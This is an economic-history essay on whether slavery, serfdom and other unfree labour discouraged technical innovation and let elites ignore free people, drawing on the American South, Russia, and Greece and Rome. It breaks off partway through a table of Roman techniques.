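# Did Abundant Unfree Labour Suppress Innovation and Elite Accountability?

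## What is claimed about unfree labour, innovation and accountability?

Unfree labour is work that people cannot leave, either because the law forbids it or because circumstances make it impossible. Slaves, serfs, debt bondsmen and the helots of ancient Sparta were all unfree labourers. Economic historians have long debated two claims about how such labour affects the societies that rely on it. The incentive claim is that access to unfree labour reduces the reward for inventing or adopting better techniques. The consent claim is that it lets rulers or elites ignore the wishes of free people, whose work, taxes or military service they no longer need. The evidence comes mainly from Greece and Rome, the plantation Americas, Imperial Russia and the slave armies of the medieval Muslim world. Both claims are also relevant to a possible future in which AI systems do most of the work and rulers depend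 less on their citizens.

Either claim can be true without the other. If planters bought every new seed and machine on the market but kept poor free men out of every office, only the consent claim would be true of them. If landlords' serfs still used their grandfathers' tools, but the landlords lost their seats in an assembly whenever free townsmen voted against them, only the incentive claim would be true. Tools, patents and crop yields are evidence about the incentive claim, while voting rights, taxes and concessions are evidence about the consent claim.

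### Forms of unfree labour

The economist Jeffrey Rogers Hummel, in *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought*, defines chattel slavery as the ownership of one person by another. A 1956 United Nations convention defines serfdom and debt bondage (FCDO, 1957). A serf is a tenant bound by law, custom or agreement to live and labour on another person's land and to render some fixed service. Debt bondage arises when a debtor pledges personal service as security, and the creditor either does not count the reasonable value of the work against the debt or sets no limit to its length and nature. Under helotage, the Spartan system, a subject farming population worked the land for Spartan citizens. Historians still dispute how far the helots belonged to the state and how far to individual citizens.

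| Form | Who holds the worker | Can the holder sell the worker? | Who collects the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattel slavery | An individual owner | Yes, singly and apart from family or land | The owner, who pays for upkeep |
| Serfdom | The lord, through the land | With the land; apart from it only in some places, Russia among them | The lord takes labour, crops or money, and the serf lives on the rest |
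| Helotage | A Spartan citizen, under state rules | Not outside Spartan territory | The citizen takes a share of the harvest, and the helot household lives on the rest |
| Debt bondage | The creditor, through the debt | No, though a creditor may pass the debt to someone else | The creditor, often without reducing the debt |

Practice varied within each row. Adam Smith (1776), in *Of the Different Progress of Opulence in Different Nations*, the third book of *The Wealth of Nations*, described medieval serfs whose lords owned whatever they acquired. Many Russian serfs, however, had trades and goods of their own and paid their lord a yearly sum.

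The number of unfree workers matters less than whether the elite lives off them. Nearly every British colony in North America had slaves before the Revolution, as Hummel notes, but slavery's economic importance varied. The Irish economist John Elliott Cairnes, in *The Slave Power* (1862), described slavery in the northern states as one minor industry among many. In the South it was almost the only one, and the four million slaves made up a third of the population. Historians often reserve the term "slave society" for places like the South, where the elite draws most of its income from slaves, and call the others "societies with slaves". The consent claim applies mainly to slave societies, because a merchant with two enslaved servants still needs free customers, sailors and clerks.

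### Invention, adoption and output per worker

Invention is creating a new technique, and adoption is using an existing one. A planter who buys a better cotton gin from a northern workshop adopts a technique without inventing one. Output per worker can rise without either, for example when workers move to richer soil or an overseer makes them work faster. Hummel cites a later argument by defenders of the efficiency of slave plantations that gangs of slaves did in about 35 minutes what a free farmer did in an hour. Even if that figure is right, a faster pace is not evidence of a better method.

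Liberty Matters (2026), an online essay series, highlights Smith's view that a stream of improvements comes from the people who do the work. The incentive claim therefore covers workers as well as owners. Owners may have little reason to save labour, and workers may have little reason to suggest how. Smith wrote that a person who cannot acquire property has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible. He compared the slave with the *métayer*, a free sharecropper who kept half the crop. The sharecropper had good reason to work hard, but no reason to invest his own savings in improving the land, because the landlord would take half of whatever they produced.

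### Who is accountable to whom

Elite accountability is the ability of others to constrain or replace those who hold power, or to extract concessions from them. It covers three relations, and unfree labour may strengthen accountability in some and weaken it in others.

A ruler may answer to an elite, for example when a king needs his nobles' money or soldiers. Unfree labour can strengthen the elite by giving landowners an independent income, which makes them harder for a king to bully. It can also weaken the elite if the ruler buys his own slaves and arms them.

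An elite may be accountable to free commoners. Smith wrote that in England a lease for life worth forty shillings a year carried a vote for a Member of Parliament, and landlords treated all small farmers with more respect because many of them held such leases. In Scotland no lease carried a vote, and landlords respected their tenants less. The consent claim is mostly about this relation between elites and free commoners, and the argument is that if slaves work the land, the landlord has no tenants whose votes or goodwill he needs.

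Rulers and elites may also be accountable to unfree people, who cannot vote and are seldom heard in court but can run away, revolt or work slowly. These threats sometimes won concessions. According to Hummel, the risk of runaways led owners in Delaware and Maryland to free slaves more quickly, and by 1860 nine in ten of Delaware's African Americans were free. An elite can be responsive to free voters and merciless to slaves, so the claim that slavery "reduced accountability" means little unless it specifies who was accountable to whom.

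### The origin of the debate

The American argument began with the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who compared Kentucky and Ohio, on opposite banks of the Ohio River, in *Democracy in America* (1835). Their soil and climate were alike, and he thought they differed only in that Kentucky allowed slavery. Kentucky was twelve years older, yet the 1830 census counted 688,844 people there and 937,679 in Ohio. He attributed this partly to cost, since an employer pays a free worker only when there is work, while a master must keep a slave through childhood and old age. He also argued that white Kentuckians looked down on work because slaves did it, and that those with energy either stayed idle or crossed the river.

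That last observation weakens his comparison. If enterprising Kentuckians moved to Ohio, part of Ohio's lead came from people Kentucky had lost, so the gap between the two banks of the river overstates the harm slavery did to the two states combined.

Cairnes turned the contrast into a theory during the American Civil War, when much of the British press sympathised with the South. He argued that masters kept slaves ignorant and gave them no motive to think, so slaves could not do the careful work of manufacturing or commerce. They could be used only for farming rich soil in large gangs. This took a lot of capital, because planters had to buy their workers outright while other employers paid weekly wages, and so wealth collected in few hands. Poor whites, about five million by his count, had no land worth working and would not do what they saw as slaves' work.

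Cairnes drew his political conclusion from his economic one. He argued that slaves made the men of capital "independent of [the] services" of poor whites, and that the South, under democratic forms, was "an uncontrolled despotism, wielded by a compact oligarchy". This is nearly the modern form of the consent claim. Cairnes merged it with the incentive claim, as later writers have often done. Some of his premises were wrong. Hummel describes enslaved carpenters and masons who chose their own employers, and slaves who worked in southern factories.

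In the early twentieth century the southern historian Ulrich Phillips argued that slavery had become unprofitable for planters by the 1850s. Economists overturned that view from 1958 onwards, and in 1974 Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman went much further in *Time on the Cross*. Thomas Weiss, reviewing the book's reception for the Economic History Association, lists its ten "principal corrections" of the older view. These include the claims that buying a slave was generally a highly profitable investment, that slavery was growing stronger on the eve of the Civil War, and that southern slave agriculture was 35 percent more efficient than northern family farming.

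Critics attacked almost every step. Richard Sutch, one of the leading critics, explains what the 35 percent measured in *The Economics of African American Slavery* (2018). Fogel and Engerman divided the money value of each region's farm output by a weighted average of the labour, land and capital that went into it. Northern farms grew no cotton, so the index depended heavily on what cotton earned, and the cotton crop was extraordinary in 1859, the year they used. When the economic historian Gavin Wright held the mix of crops constant, the advantage of slave farms disappeared. Fogel and Engerman later dropped their claim that the figures proved enslaved workers were diligent, but they kept defending the calculation.

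Economists and historians accepted more of the book than this suggests. Weiss reports a 1995 survey in which nearly all of them accepted that slavery was profitable, and only 28 percent of the economists and 35 percent of the historians rejected the proposition that slave farming was efficient compared with free farming. The profit finding is secure, but the efficiency finding is still disputed. It would not decide the incentive claim anyway, because evidence from 1859 alone cannot show whether planters were improving their methods faster or slower than free farmers in the preceding decades.

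### How historians test the claims

Tocqueville's method is now known as a border comparison. The historian picks places so close together that soil, weather and markets should be the same, and looks for differences that follow the legal line. Economists still apply it to the borders of the slave states, with far better data. Its main weakness was visible as early as 1862, in a footnote where Cairnes copied out land values for the counties on either side of the Ohio:

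| Free-state counties | Value per acre | Facing Kentucky counties | Slaves in the Kentucky counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $32.34 | $18.27 | 10 percent |
| Indiana | $11.34 | $10.44 | 21 percent |
| Illinois | $4.65 | $4.54 | 18 percent |

The gap in land prices is widest where slaves were fewest, and it almost vanishes downstream. Something besides slavery must have raised prices on the Ohio side, most likely Cincinnati. In his main text, Cairnes preferred to compare whole states, with land at $8 an acre in Virginia and $20 in Ohio, which hides these local differences.

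Difference-in-differences compares changes over time, so the places compared can start at different levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a province frees its serfs and its harvest rises from 10 bushels an acre to 15, while a neighbouring province that never had serfs goes from 12 to 14. The neighbour's gain of 2 is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, from causes such as better weather or higher grain prices. Subtracting it from the first province's gain of 5 gives an estimated effect of emancipation of 3. The estimate is unreliable if harvests in the two provinces were already growing at different rates, for example because the government freed the serfs first where farming was already improving.

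Historians can use an instrumental variable when the outcome they are studying may have affected where slavery spread, as when planters took slaves to places that were already rich. They look for an outside influence, such as climate, that made slavery more common and could affect the outcome only through slavery. Suppose that slaves' share of the population was 30 percentage points higher in districts with a long, hot growing season than in cooler ones, and that land there was worth 6 percent less. Dividing 6 by 30 gives an estimated 2 percent fall in land value for each 10-point rise in that share. But heat also brings malaria and changes which crops will grow. If either lowered land values directly, the estimate would wrongly include that loss as an effect of slavery.

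These methods all need outcomes that somebody has counted. Censuses recorded land values and harvests, but not how far an elite heeded its neighbours. Researchers who study the consent claim have to use indirect measures, such as the share of men who could vote, taxes on the rich or spending on schools, and these can change for reasons unrelated to how far the elite heeded others.

### Profit to owners and benefit to society

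Slave owners earned roughly what other investors earned: 6 to 8 percent a year in Sutch's best estimate, 8 to 10 percent in Hummel's. It is tempting to read this as a sign that slavery worked well as an economic system, but the market for slaves would have produced a normal return almost regardless. Buyers bid the price of an enslaved person up or down to the value of the income they expected:

price = (R₁ − C₁)/(1 + r) + (R₂ − C₂)/(1 + r)² + … over the person's remaining life

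R is the value of what the person produced each year, C is the cost of upkeep and supervision, and r is the market interest rate. In a simple example, if net income were $96 a year forever and interest were 8 percent, the price would be $1,200, about what a prime field hand cost in the mid-1850s. If the income halved, the price would fall to $600 and the next buyer would still earn 8 percent. The economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer, who published the first modern calculation in 1958, recognised this. Sutch reports that they called profitability "more or less guaranteed" wherever the market worked properly.

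A private gain also need not be a gain for the country. Cairnes argued in 1862 that the same process can raise the profits of one class and shrink the income of the whole, and Hummel compares slavery with piracy, which is also profitable. Coercion made people work longer and harder than they would have chosen to at any wage on offer. By Fogel and Engerman's own figures, slaves lost $84 million as a result in 1850 while planters gained about $10 million, a net loss of around a tenth of the South's income. Planters also passed some of their costs to others. Most able-bodied white men, whether or not they owned slaves, had to serve on the patrols that hunted runaways, or pay a fine or a substitute. Hummel values that time at $4.5 million a year or more.

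Slavery may not even have increased cotton output. The proper comparison is with the South that free settlers would have built on the same land, and Wright (2022), in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, thinks it unclear whether slavery produced more cotton than free family farmers would have grown there.

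## Why might owners of unfree workers have less reason to innovate?

A planter could earn a normal return on his slaves and still have little reason to improve his methods. Economists and historians have suggested four reasons. Unfree workers may be so cheap that machines are not profitable. Workers may withhold effort and ideas from an owner who would keep the gains. Owners may hold their wealth in people instead of in land, towns or machines. And a society that relies on unfree labour may have too few schools to train mechanics and too few customers for inventions.

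### Cheap labour and machines

Induced innovation is the idea that inventors and investors try to use less of whichever input is scarce or expensive. The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention". In 1962 the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarcer and more expensive.

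The economist Daron Acemoglu collects similar arguments in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010). Robert Allen has argued that the spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine spread quickly in eighteenth-century Britain because wages were high, and slowly in France and India because wages were lower. Mark Elvin has argued that Chinese spinners abandoned a sophisticated fourteenth-century hemp-spinning wheel, and did not use it for cotton, largely because labour was so cheap. According to the incentive claim, if expensive labour encourages the use of machines, cheap unfree labour should discourage it.

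Acemoglu shows that scarce labour encourages techniques that lower the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker, and discourages techniques that raise it. He calls the first kind strongly labour-saving and the second strongly labour-complementary. Expensive labour also cuts firms' profits and leaves fewer workers to use a new technique, and both effects discourage innovation.

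Plentiful unfree labour should discourage labour-saving techniques such as threshing machines and encourage better seed. A threshing machine leaves extra workers with little to do in the barn, so it is worth most to a farmer who is short of workers. A seed that adds 10 bushels to each worker's harvest is worth 1,000 bushels to the owner of 100 workers but 50 to a family with five.

Some inventions save labour in one task and make it more valuable in another. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separates the fibre from the seed, reduced the labour needed to clean cotton but made workers in the cotton fields more valuable. The economist Evsey Domar notes in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) that the gin made slavery much more profitable.

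Acemoglu also distinguishes a change of technique from an advance. In a competitive economy where each firm chooses its own technique, firms already use the one that yields the most net output from the labour available. If labour becomes slightly scarcer, they switch techniques, but the switch adds nothing to net output. Scarcity can bring an advance only under other conditions, such as when one firm's improvements help other firms or an inventor sells the same design to many users. By the same reasoning, a landlord who rejects a machine because his labour is cheap may not reduce the economy's net output that year. The economy loses later if the machine's makers and users would have learned from it how to build a better one.

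### What an unfree worker costs the owner

The cheap-labour argument depends on unfree workers being cheap, but upkeep is only part of the cost of using a slave. The rest is opportunity cost, what a worker or asset would earn in its best alternative use. For example, an owner who keeps a slave gives up the interest he could earn on the sale price.

Suppose a machine costs 100 a year and replaces 1.5 workers. A free worker's wage is 100 a year. A slave costs 40 a year in upkeep and could be sold for 900, which would earn the owner 90 a year at 10 percent. A serf also costs 40 a year, but the lord can neither sell him nor give him other work.

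| Worker | Yearly cost of one worker | Saving from replacing 1.5 workers | Gain after paying for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free worker | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Slave with a market price of 900 | 40 + 90 = 130 | 195 | 95 |
| Serf whom the lord cannot sell or redeploy | 40 | 60 | −40 |

The slave owner gains most from a machine because he can sell the slaves it replaces, whereas the lord does not buy the machine. This is the main objection to the cheap-labour argument, and it is a good one wherever slaves trade freely. Buyers bid slave prices up to match expected income, so a rise in the value of slave labour in one district raised prices across the market and gave every owner a reason to use slaves sparingly.

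The machine stops saving money if the price of a slave falls below about 267, because a slave then costs less than 67 a year. The price could fall that far if a conqueror flooded the market with captives, or if enough planters bought the machine and sold slaves. In the second case, each planter would gain from mechanising first, but slaveholders as a group would lose much of their wealth.

Even the saving of 60 is too high for a serf. A lord saves the upkeep only if he can turn the serf out, and a serf who feeds himself from his own plot costs the lord almost nothing. But a Russian lord could let his serfs work in town in return for a yearly payment to him. If that payment came to more than 67 per serf, the machine would be profitable.

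Owners also had little reason to buy a machine that made work less exhausting without making it faster. A free worker might accept a lower wage for an easier job, so his employer would share the benefit. An owner who could compel the work gained only if the slave lived longer or worked better. In *One Giant Leap*, a study of emancipation in the United States, Hornbeck and Logan (2025) argue that coercion pushed the full cost of labour far above its benefit, and that enslaved people bore that cost. Because owners did not bear it, they had little reason to reduce it.

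### Hidden effort and ideas

The ratchet effect occurs when workers hold back effort because higher output today brings a higher quota tomorrow. Suppose an overseer expects 100 pounds of cotton a day and a slave picks 130. If the overseer then raises the quota to 120, the slave has gained one day's approval but must work harder for the rest of his life. A slave who expects this has reason to pick only 100. He also has reason to hide ideas that save labour, because if he finds a way to finish ten hours' work in eight, he will probably get two more hours of work.

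Free workers on piece rates also face the ratchet, in which employers demand more from workers who show they can produce more. But free workers can take their skill to another employer. If an owner promises to leave the quota alone, a slave cannot enforce the promise in court. Some masters kept such promises, and masters in Greece and Rome commonly rewarded skilled slaves.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) reaches a similar result with a formal model. An employer chooses an amount of force, *g*, such as armed guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour him. He also sets a reward for success and a punishment for failure. A worker who refuses the offer gets what she could earn elsewhere, *ū*, minus the harm *g* that the employer inflicts as she leaves. If she accepts, she chooses her effort, *a*, which is the probability that the work succeeds.

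Each extra unit of force lets the employer cut the reward for success by one unit. He pays that reward only with probability *a*, so he adds force until

cost of one more unit of force = *a*

Force is therefore worth more to an employer who wants more effort. If a worker becomes more productive, her employer wants more effort from her and uses more force to get it. Her payoff is *ū* − *g*, so becoming more productive leaves her worse off. For the same reason, a coerced worker in this model is better off with a less productive employer, while free workers usually do better with a more productive one.

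Coerced workers thus gain by being less useful to their present employer and more useful elsewhere. A serf has good reason to learn a trade that would support him in a town, but no reason to learn how to get more out of his lord's fields. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that he even has reason to sabotage the lord's equipment. In the machine example, breakages costing more than 95 a year would wipe out the slave owner's gain.

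Owners of unfree workers should have the least reason to innovate in work that needs care. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that slavery is common in jobs that need effort and rare in jobs that need care, because punishment is a poor way to make people careful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest another explanation, that careful work depends on skills coerced workers avoid acquiring. Nearly three-quarters of American slaves worked in plantation agriculture, where, according to Hummel, punishment generally cost masters less than rewards. Techniques that needed careful handling were unlikely to succeed there.

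Coercion may instead give owners more reason to innovate. In the same model, an employer who uses force invests more than one who does not, provided the investment raises output by more than it raises what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose an improvement adds 10 to the value of a successful harvest, and coercion raises the chance of success from six in ten to nine in ten. The improvement is then worth 9 on average to the employer who uses force and 6 to the one who does not. Coercion could therefore encourage improvements that owners pay for while discouraging those that come from workers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky left the effect of coercion on the choice of technology to later research.

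### Wealth held in people

In *Old South, New South* (1986), Gavin Wright called southern slave owners "laborlords", meaning that their main asset was people rather than land. By 1860 the slaves of the South were worth between $2.7 billion and $3.7 billion, according to Hummel. Coclanis, in *The Wright Stuff*, describes Wright's book as still the standard economic history of the region since the Civil War.

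The difference matters because owners could move their slaves. Wright, in *Slavery and American economic development*, treats slavery as a set of property rights as well as a way of organising work. An owner could take slaves anywhere the law allowed slavery, sell them or leave them to his heirs. The price of a slave in Georgia therefore depended on what planters across the South would pay, and a new canal there hardly changed it.

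Suppose a northern farmer and a southern planter each own property worth 10,000. The farmer has 8,000 in land, while the planter has 2,000 in land and 8,000 in slaves. A canal that raises local land values by a quarter makes the farmer 2,000 richer and the planter 500 richer, so the farmer will vote, lobby and pay for it much more readily.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*, Wright contrasts the South with the free states, where merchants and landowners together promoted canals and railways that would raise the value of their property. The New York legislature approved the most famous of these, the Erie Canal, in 1817. According to a review of Wright's book in The New York Review of Books, planters also neglected the soil and did not look for minerals.

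Laborlords also had a reason to keep other workers out, because new settlers raise the price of land but lower the price of labour. In 1861 a Mississippi convention voted 84 to 14 for secession, then rejected a resolution to reopen the African slave trade by 66 to 13. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes Wright's explanation that new imports would have threatened the wealth of thousands of slaveholders.

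Domar points out that the slave market turned the profit from slavery into capital gains. A planter whose slaves had children and rose in price grew wealthier without building anything, and so had less need to invest in barns, drains or workshops. Economists sometimes also argue that slaves absorbed savings that would otherwise have paid for machines. This argument is weaker, because when one planter buys a slave from another, the seller can invest the money.

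The New York Review of Books calls the distinction between laborlords and landlords "somewhat elusive". The same people owned the slaves and the good land, and the land was worth little without workers. Emancipation partly tests the argument, because it took away the planters' slaves but left them their land. They then began to promote towns, railways and factories, and southern industrial output, net of materials, grew by about 6 percent a year in the fifty years after 1879. But landlords supported industry only as long as it did not threaten low farm wages. The laborlord argument also explains canals and railways better than it explains tools. A planter who ignored a proposed railway still had reason to buy a better plough, because he kept the whole gain from the plough.

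### Schools and customers

New techniques need people who can read instructions, repair machines and adapt designs to local conditions. Wright notes that public schools multiplied in the free states but not in the South, where slaveholders saw slave literacy as a threat and neglected the schooling of much of the free population.

Profit alone cannot explain why slave owners limited the schooling of enslaved people. Employers of free workers hesitate to pay for general training because the worker may leave, but a slave owner kept the return. Hummel reports that a skilled blacksmith sold for 55 percent more than a prime field hand. For a field hand priced at $1,200, that is a premium of $660. Masters did train craftsmen, so the limits on schooling came at least partly from fear of revolt and escape.

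Restrictions on freeing slaves had a similar effect. In many other slave systems, slaves commonly bought their freedom, which gave them a reason to learn a well-paid trade. By the Civil War, seven southern states had banned owners from freeing slaves without the legislature's approval. Hummel argues that such laws kept many African Americans in less productive work and stifled the growth of their skills.

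The New York Review of Books gives an example, from after slavery, of what a shortage of technical knowledge could do. The most advanced steelmaking processes of the late nineteenth century needed ore with more phosphorus than the mines around Birmingham, Alabama, could supply. The local mills had to wait for northern engineers to identify and solve the problem.

One argument is that slavery reduces the number of customers who can cover the fixed cost of developing a product. If a new stove costs 10,000 to design and earns 2 on each sale, the maker must sell 5,000 to break even. Slaves had little or no money, so a county full of slaves has fewer buyers than a county full of farmers. Genovese argued in his doctoral dissertation, *The Limits of Agrarian Reform in the Slave South*, that the concentration of land and slaves in few hands prevented a large rural market from developing and so held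 back manufacturing in the towns.

Plantations also bought less than their size suggests. A planter needed enough workers to bring in the cotton harvest and had to keep them all year, so he had them grow the plantation's own food in the slack months. This reduced trade with neighbouring farms and towns.

The argument that poor local demand held back innovation is weakest where goods were easy to transport. A southern inventor could have sold stoves in Ohio, and southerners could buy stoves made there. Poor local demand therefore better explains why workshops did not grow up near plantations than why planters did not adopt machines made elsewhere.

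### Is unfree labour abundant?

Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that bondage arises where labour is scarce and land is plentiful, even though cheap unfree labour suggests a surplus of workers.

If good land is free, any worker can start a farm. An employer must pay him at least what he could earn on that farm, which leaves nothing for the employer. Landowners who do not work can then live off the land only if the government stops workers from leaving. Domar concluded that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners, but not all three.

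His main case was Russia. From the late fifteenth century the Muscovite state needed large armies but could not pay for them from taxes, so it gave its soldiers land. Land without peasants produced no income, and after 1550 many peasants left the centre of the country for newly conquered territory. Landowners competed for those who remained, and the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move. Most peasants were serfs by the middle of the seventeenth century.

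Domar did not think scarce labour was enough to produce slavery or serfdom. The American North had plenty of land but relied on family farms, because the government did not create a class of landlords or bind workers to them. He also admitted that his hypothesis could not explain why serfdom failed to return to England after the Black Death killed so many workers. Conning has since turned the hypothesis into a formal model in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, where technology and the initial ownership of land also matter.

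Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain why labour scarcity can increase or reduce coercion. Fewer workers produce less, so prices rise and each worker's effort is worth more to the employer, who uses more force. But scarcity also raises wages elsewhere, and employers use less force on workers with better alternatives. If a plague raised the value of what a serf could produce for his lord by 10 and what he could earn in town by 20, coercion would fall. If the figures were reversed, it would rise.

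They suggest that western Europe after the Black Death was like the first case, because serfs could leave for its towns, and that eastern Europe was like the second, because its towns were few and weak and western demand for its grain was strong. They also note that scarcity can discourage coercion in another way, because an employer who pays for guards in advance wastes the money if he cannot find workers.

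Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, used this framework to study 11,349 serf villages in 1757 in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Villages with more land per worker faced more coercion on balance, although the effect weakened as land per worker rose. This supports Domar within one serf society, but it cannot explain why some countries had serfdom and others did not.

Unfree labour is therefore "abundant" mainly from the owner's point of view. A lord may have more workers than he can use while the country is short of them, because serfdom keeps spare workers from moving to employers who need them. In the machine example, a lord paying 40 rejects a machine that employers paying the free wage of 100 would buy.

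In a crowded country the free wage might be only 45. No employer there, even one hiring free workers, would buy the machine, because it would save only 67.50 a year. Domar expected serfdom to disappear in such places, since a free worker would cost little more than a serf. A historian therefore has to compare free workers' wages in a serf society and a free one before blaming serfdom for a lack of machines.

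Domar also doubted that technical progress would end slavery on its own. Suppose a free worker produces 150 and earns 100, while a slave produces 120 and costs 40. The owner keeps 80 from the slave but would keep only 50 from the free worker, so he has no reason to free the slave even though the slave produces 30 less. Technical progress may widen this gap, but it may also raise the free worker's wage while the slave's upkeep stays the same.

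### Predictions that historians can check

| Mechanism | What historians should find if it operates |
|---|---|
| Cheap labour | Fewer labour-replacing machines where lords could not sell or move workers, and more machines when slaves became dearer or workers left. No similar lag in better seed. |
| Hidden effort and ideas | More improvement where serfs paid a fixed sum and kept the rest than where they owed days of labour. Few coerced workers in jobs that need care, unless they earn rewards. |
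| Wealth held in people | Less support for canals and railways from slave owners than from landowners of equal wealth, and a change in the same families' behaviour after emancipation. |
| Schools and customers | Fewer schools and local workshops, even for the free population, but little effect on the purchase of machines made elsewhere. |

The predictions of the cheap-labour mechanism are the easiest to distinguish from those of the other mechanisms. When a government frees its serfs, as Russia did in 1861, it changes workers' incentives, landlords' wealth and household spending at once, so any of these could explain a rise in harvests. An event that removes workers without changing the rights of those who stay, such as the Mississippi flood of 1927, comes closer to isolating the effect of the price of labour.

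Timing can also help separate the effect of labour costs from that of schooling. Landowners would be expected to buy machines within a few harvests of labour becoming more expensive, whereas a school that opened in the year of emancipation would not produce trained mechanics for a decade or more.

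## Did slavery hold back technology in Greece and Rome?

Classical Athens and Roman Italy relied heavily on slaves, and for most of the twentieth century historians also thought them technologically stagnant. The incentive claim was an obvious explanation. Schneider (2008) notes in *Technology* that almost everything published on the subject before 1984 took the stagnation for granted. Archaeologists have since found far more machinery than those historians knew of, but classicists still disagree about how widely people used it and whether slavery made any difference.

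### Finley's argument

The historian Moses Finley gave the most influential account of the stagnation in his 1965 article "Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World". He listed the main Greek and Roman inventions, including gears, the screw, the water-mill, glass-blowing and concrete, and thought the list short for a civilisation that lasted some 1,500 years. The basic methods of farming, metalworking, pottery and weaving were all older.

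Finley also argued, in a passage that the blog post *Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (2015) quotes, that ancient states had only two remedies when their populations grew. They could send people away to settle elsewhere or bring in booty and tribute from conquered peoples. He took this as proof that they could not raise productivity by much.

Finley blamed the attitudes of the rich. The social theorist Jon Elster, reviewing Finley's books in the London Review of Books, says the argument is about "the social psychology of the wealthy, not … lack of skill or capital". Rich Greeks and Romans wanted land, and spent their income on politics and display. Cicero wrote in 44 BC that small-scale trade was vulgar and that nothing in a workshop was fit for a gentleman. The rich therefore stayed out of workshops, leaving them to people with little money.

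Finley later added a story that several Roman writers told about the emperor Tiberius. A man showed him unbreakable glass and expected a reward. Tiberius had him beheaded so that gold would not lose its value. Finley did not vouch for the story, but he noticed that none of the writers found it odd that the inventor asked an emperor for a reward rather than an investor for capital.

The argument about slavery and technology mainly concerned slavery's effect on masters. Finley quoted a Louisville merchant who told Tocqueville that slavery "deprives us of the energy and spirit of enterprise" of the free states. Finley thought the comparison with Greece and Rome was valid if made with caution. Elster reads him as blaming the mentality of slave owners rather than the presence of slaves.

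The distinction matters for testing the claim. An owner who rejects a water-mill because his slaves grind flour more cheaply will change his mind when slaves become expensive, but one who thinks milling is beneath him will not.

Slavery may have helped to create those attitudes, and Elster suggests it was one source of the ancient disgust with labour. But an elite can despise trade even where slavery is rare. French nobles before the Revolution risked losing their privileges if they went into trade, although France itself had almost no slaves.

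### Vespasian's columns

In the best-known anecdote about Roman technology, from Suetonius's *The Life of Vespasian*, an engineer offered to move some heavy columns to the Capitol cheaply. Vespasian, emperor from AD 69 to 79, rewarded him well but refused to use the invention, saying, "You must let me feed my poor commons."

The commons were free citizens, so the story is poor evidence that slavery discouraged machines. If slaves had been hauling the columns, no citizen would have lost wages to the device.

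Lionel Casson argued that gangs of slaves carried out Rome's public works, and he reinterpreted the passage to fit this view. Brunt (1980), in *Free Labour and Public Works at Rome*, called that interpretation impossible and argued that free day-labourers did much of the work. Gerding (2019), in *Public building and clientage*, reports that most scholars now side with Brunt, partly because building work was intermittent and day-labourers, unlike slaves, cost nothing between jobs.

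Gerding also cites Janet DeLaine's study of the Baths of Caracalla, which found that almost 80 percent of the cost went on the workforce. An emperor could get money to the urban poor by building, and a machine that cut the labour bill would have defeated that purpose. Vespasian's refusal was thus closer to the reverse of the consent claim, since he turned down a labour-saving technology because he cared about the goodwill of free people.

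The story may not be true. Geoffrey de Ste Croix thought it was fictional, because an emperor with such a device would have used it on military fortifications. Brunt reports that Ste Croix still accepted the story as a sign that Romans expected the common people to earn wages on public works.

### Aristotle's self-working tools

Aristotle came close to stating the connection between machines and slavery. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, he imagined tools that worked on command or anticipated what people wanted, like the statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus and the wheeled tripods of the god Hephaestus. He wrote that if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves.

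He may have meant this as an absurdity, to show that slavery was necessary. But other Greeks enjoyed the same idea. In a fifth-century BC comedy by Crates, a character promises a world without slaves, in which tables lay themselves and cups go off to be washed when called.

On one interpretation, the Greeks could imagine robots because they had slaves. A robot was a substitute slave that took orders. By the third century BC, engineers in the Greek kingdoms that followed Alexander the Great were building moving figures for show. A parade under King Ptolemy II of Egypt included a statue that stood up, poured milk from a golden bowl and sat down again. Only the very rich could pay for such devices, and because their wealth came from a society that depended on slavery, they had no interest in machines that would replace slaves.

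The argument is ingenious but attributes too much to slavery. A mechanical statue had to stand up only a few times in an afternoon, while a powered loom would have had to run all day, and Greek engineers had no good source of power for that. Rulers in countries without slaves also paid for mechanical toys. In the 1730s the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson delighted Paris with a mechanical duck, half a century before anyone had a working power loom. But Vaucanson later designed an automatic silk loom, and there is no sign that anyone in Ptolemy's Alexandria tried to design one.

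Greek engineers also built useful machines in this period, including the water-lifting wheel and the Archimedean screw, a spiral inside a tube that raises water as it turns. The Romans later used both to drain mines. Defenders of the slavery explanation reply that mines were a special case, because they were far from the main sources of slaves and killed workers quickly. That could be right, but without slave prices from the mining districts it is a guess. No evidence could count against the theory if its defenders attribute every machine the Romans used to a shortage of slaves and every machine they did not use to slavery.

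### What archaeologists found

Finley and earlier historians relied mostly on ancient texts, which seldom described farm equipment or workshops. In *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world*, Greene (2000) reconsidered Finley's article using newer archaeological evidence. Greene pointed to the wide use of water-mills, frequent improvements to wine and oil presses, and the mass production of pottery in moulds. A stone from a Spanish mine has dents so regular that a mechanical hammer probably made them, by the end of the second century AD.

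Flohr (2021), in *Innovation and invention*, surveys what archaeologists now know. The table lists some of the main techniques and their likely effects on labour.

| Technique | Where and when | Likely effect on labour |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Italy, common from the mid-second century BC | Less skilled stonecutting, more unskilled work |
| Glass-blowing | The Levant, mid-first century BC, then Italy | Many more vessels, still made by skilled hands |
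| Mills turned by horses or mules | Italy, from the late Republic | Less grinding by hand |
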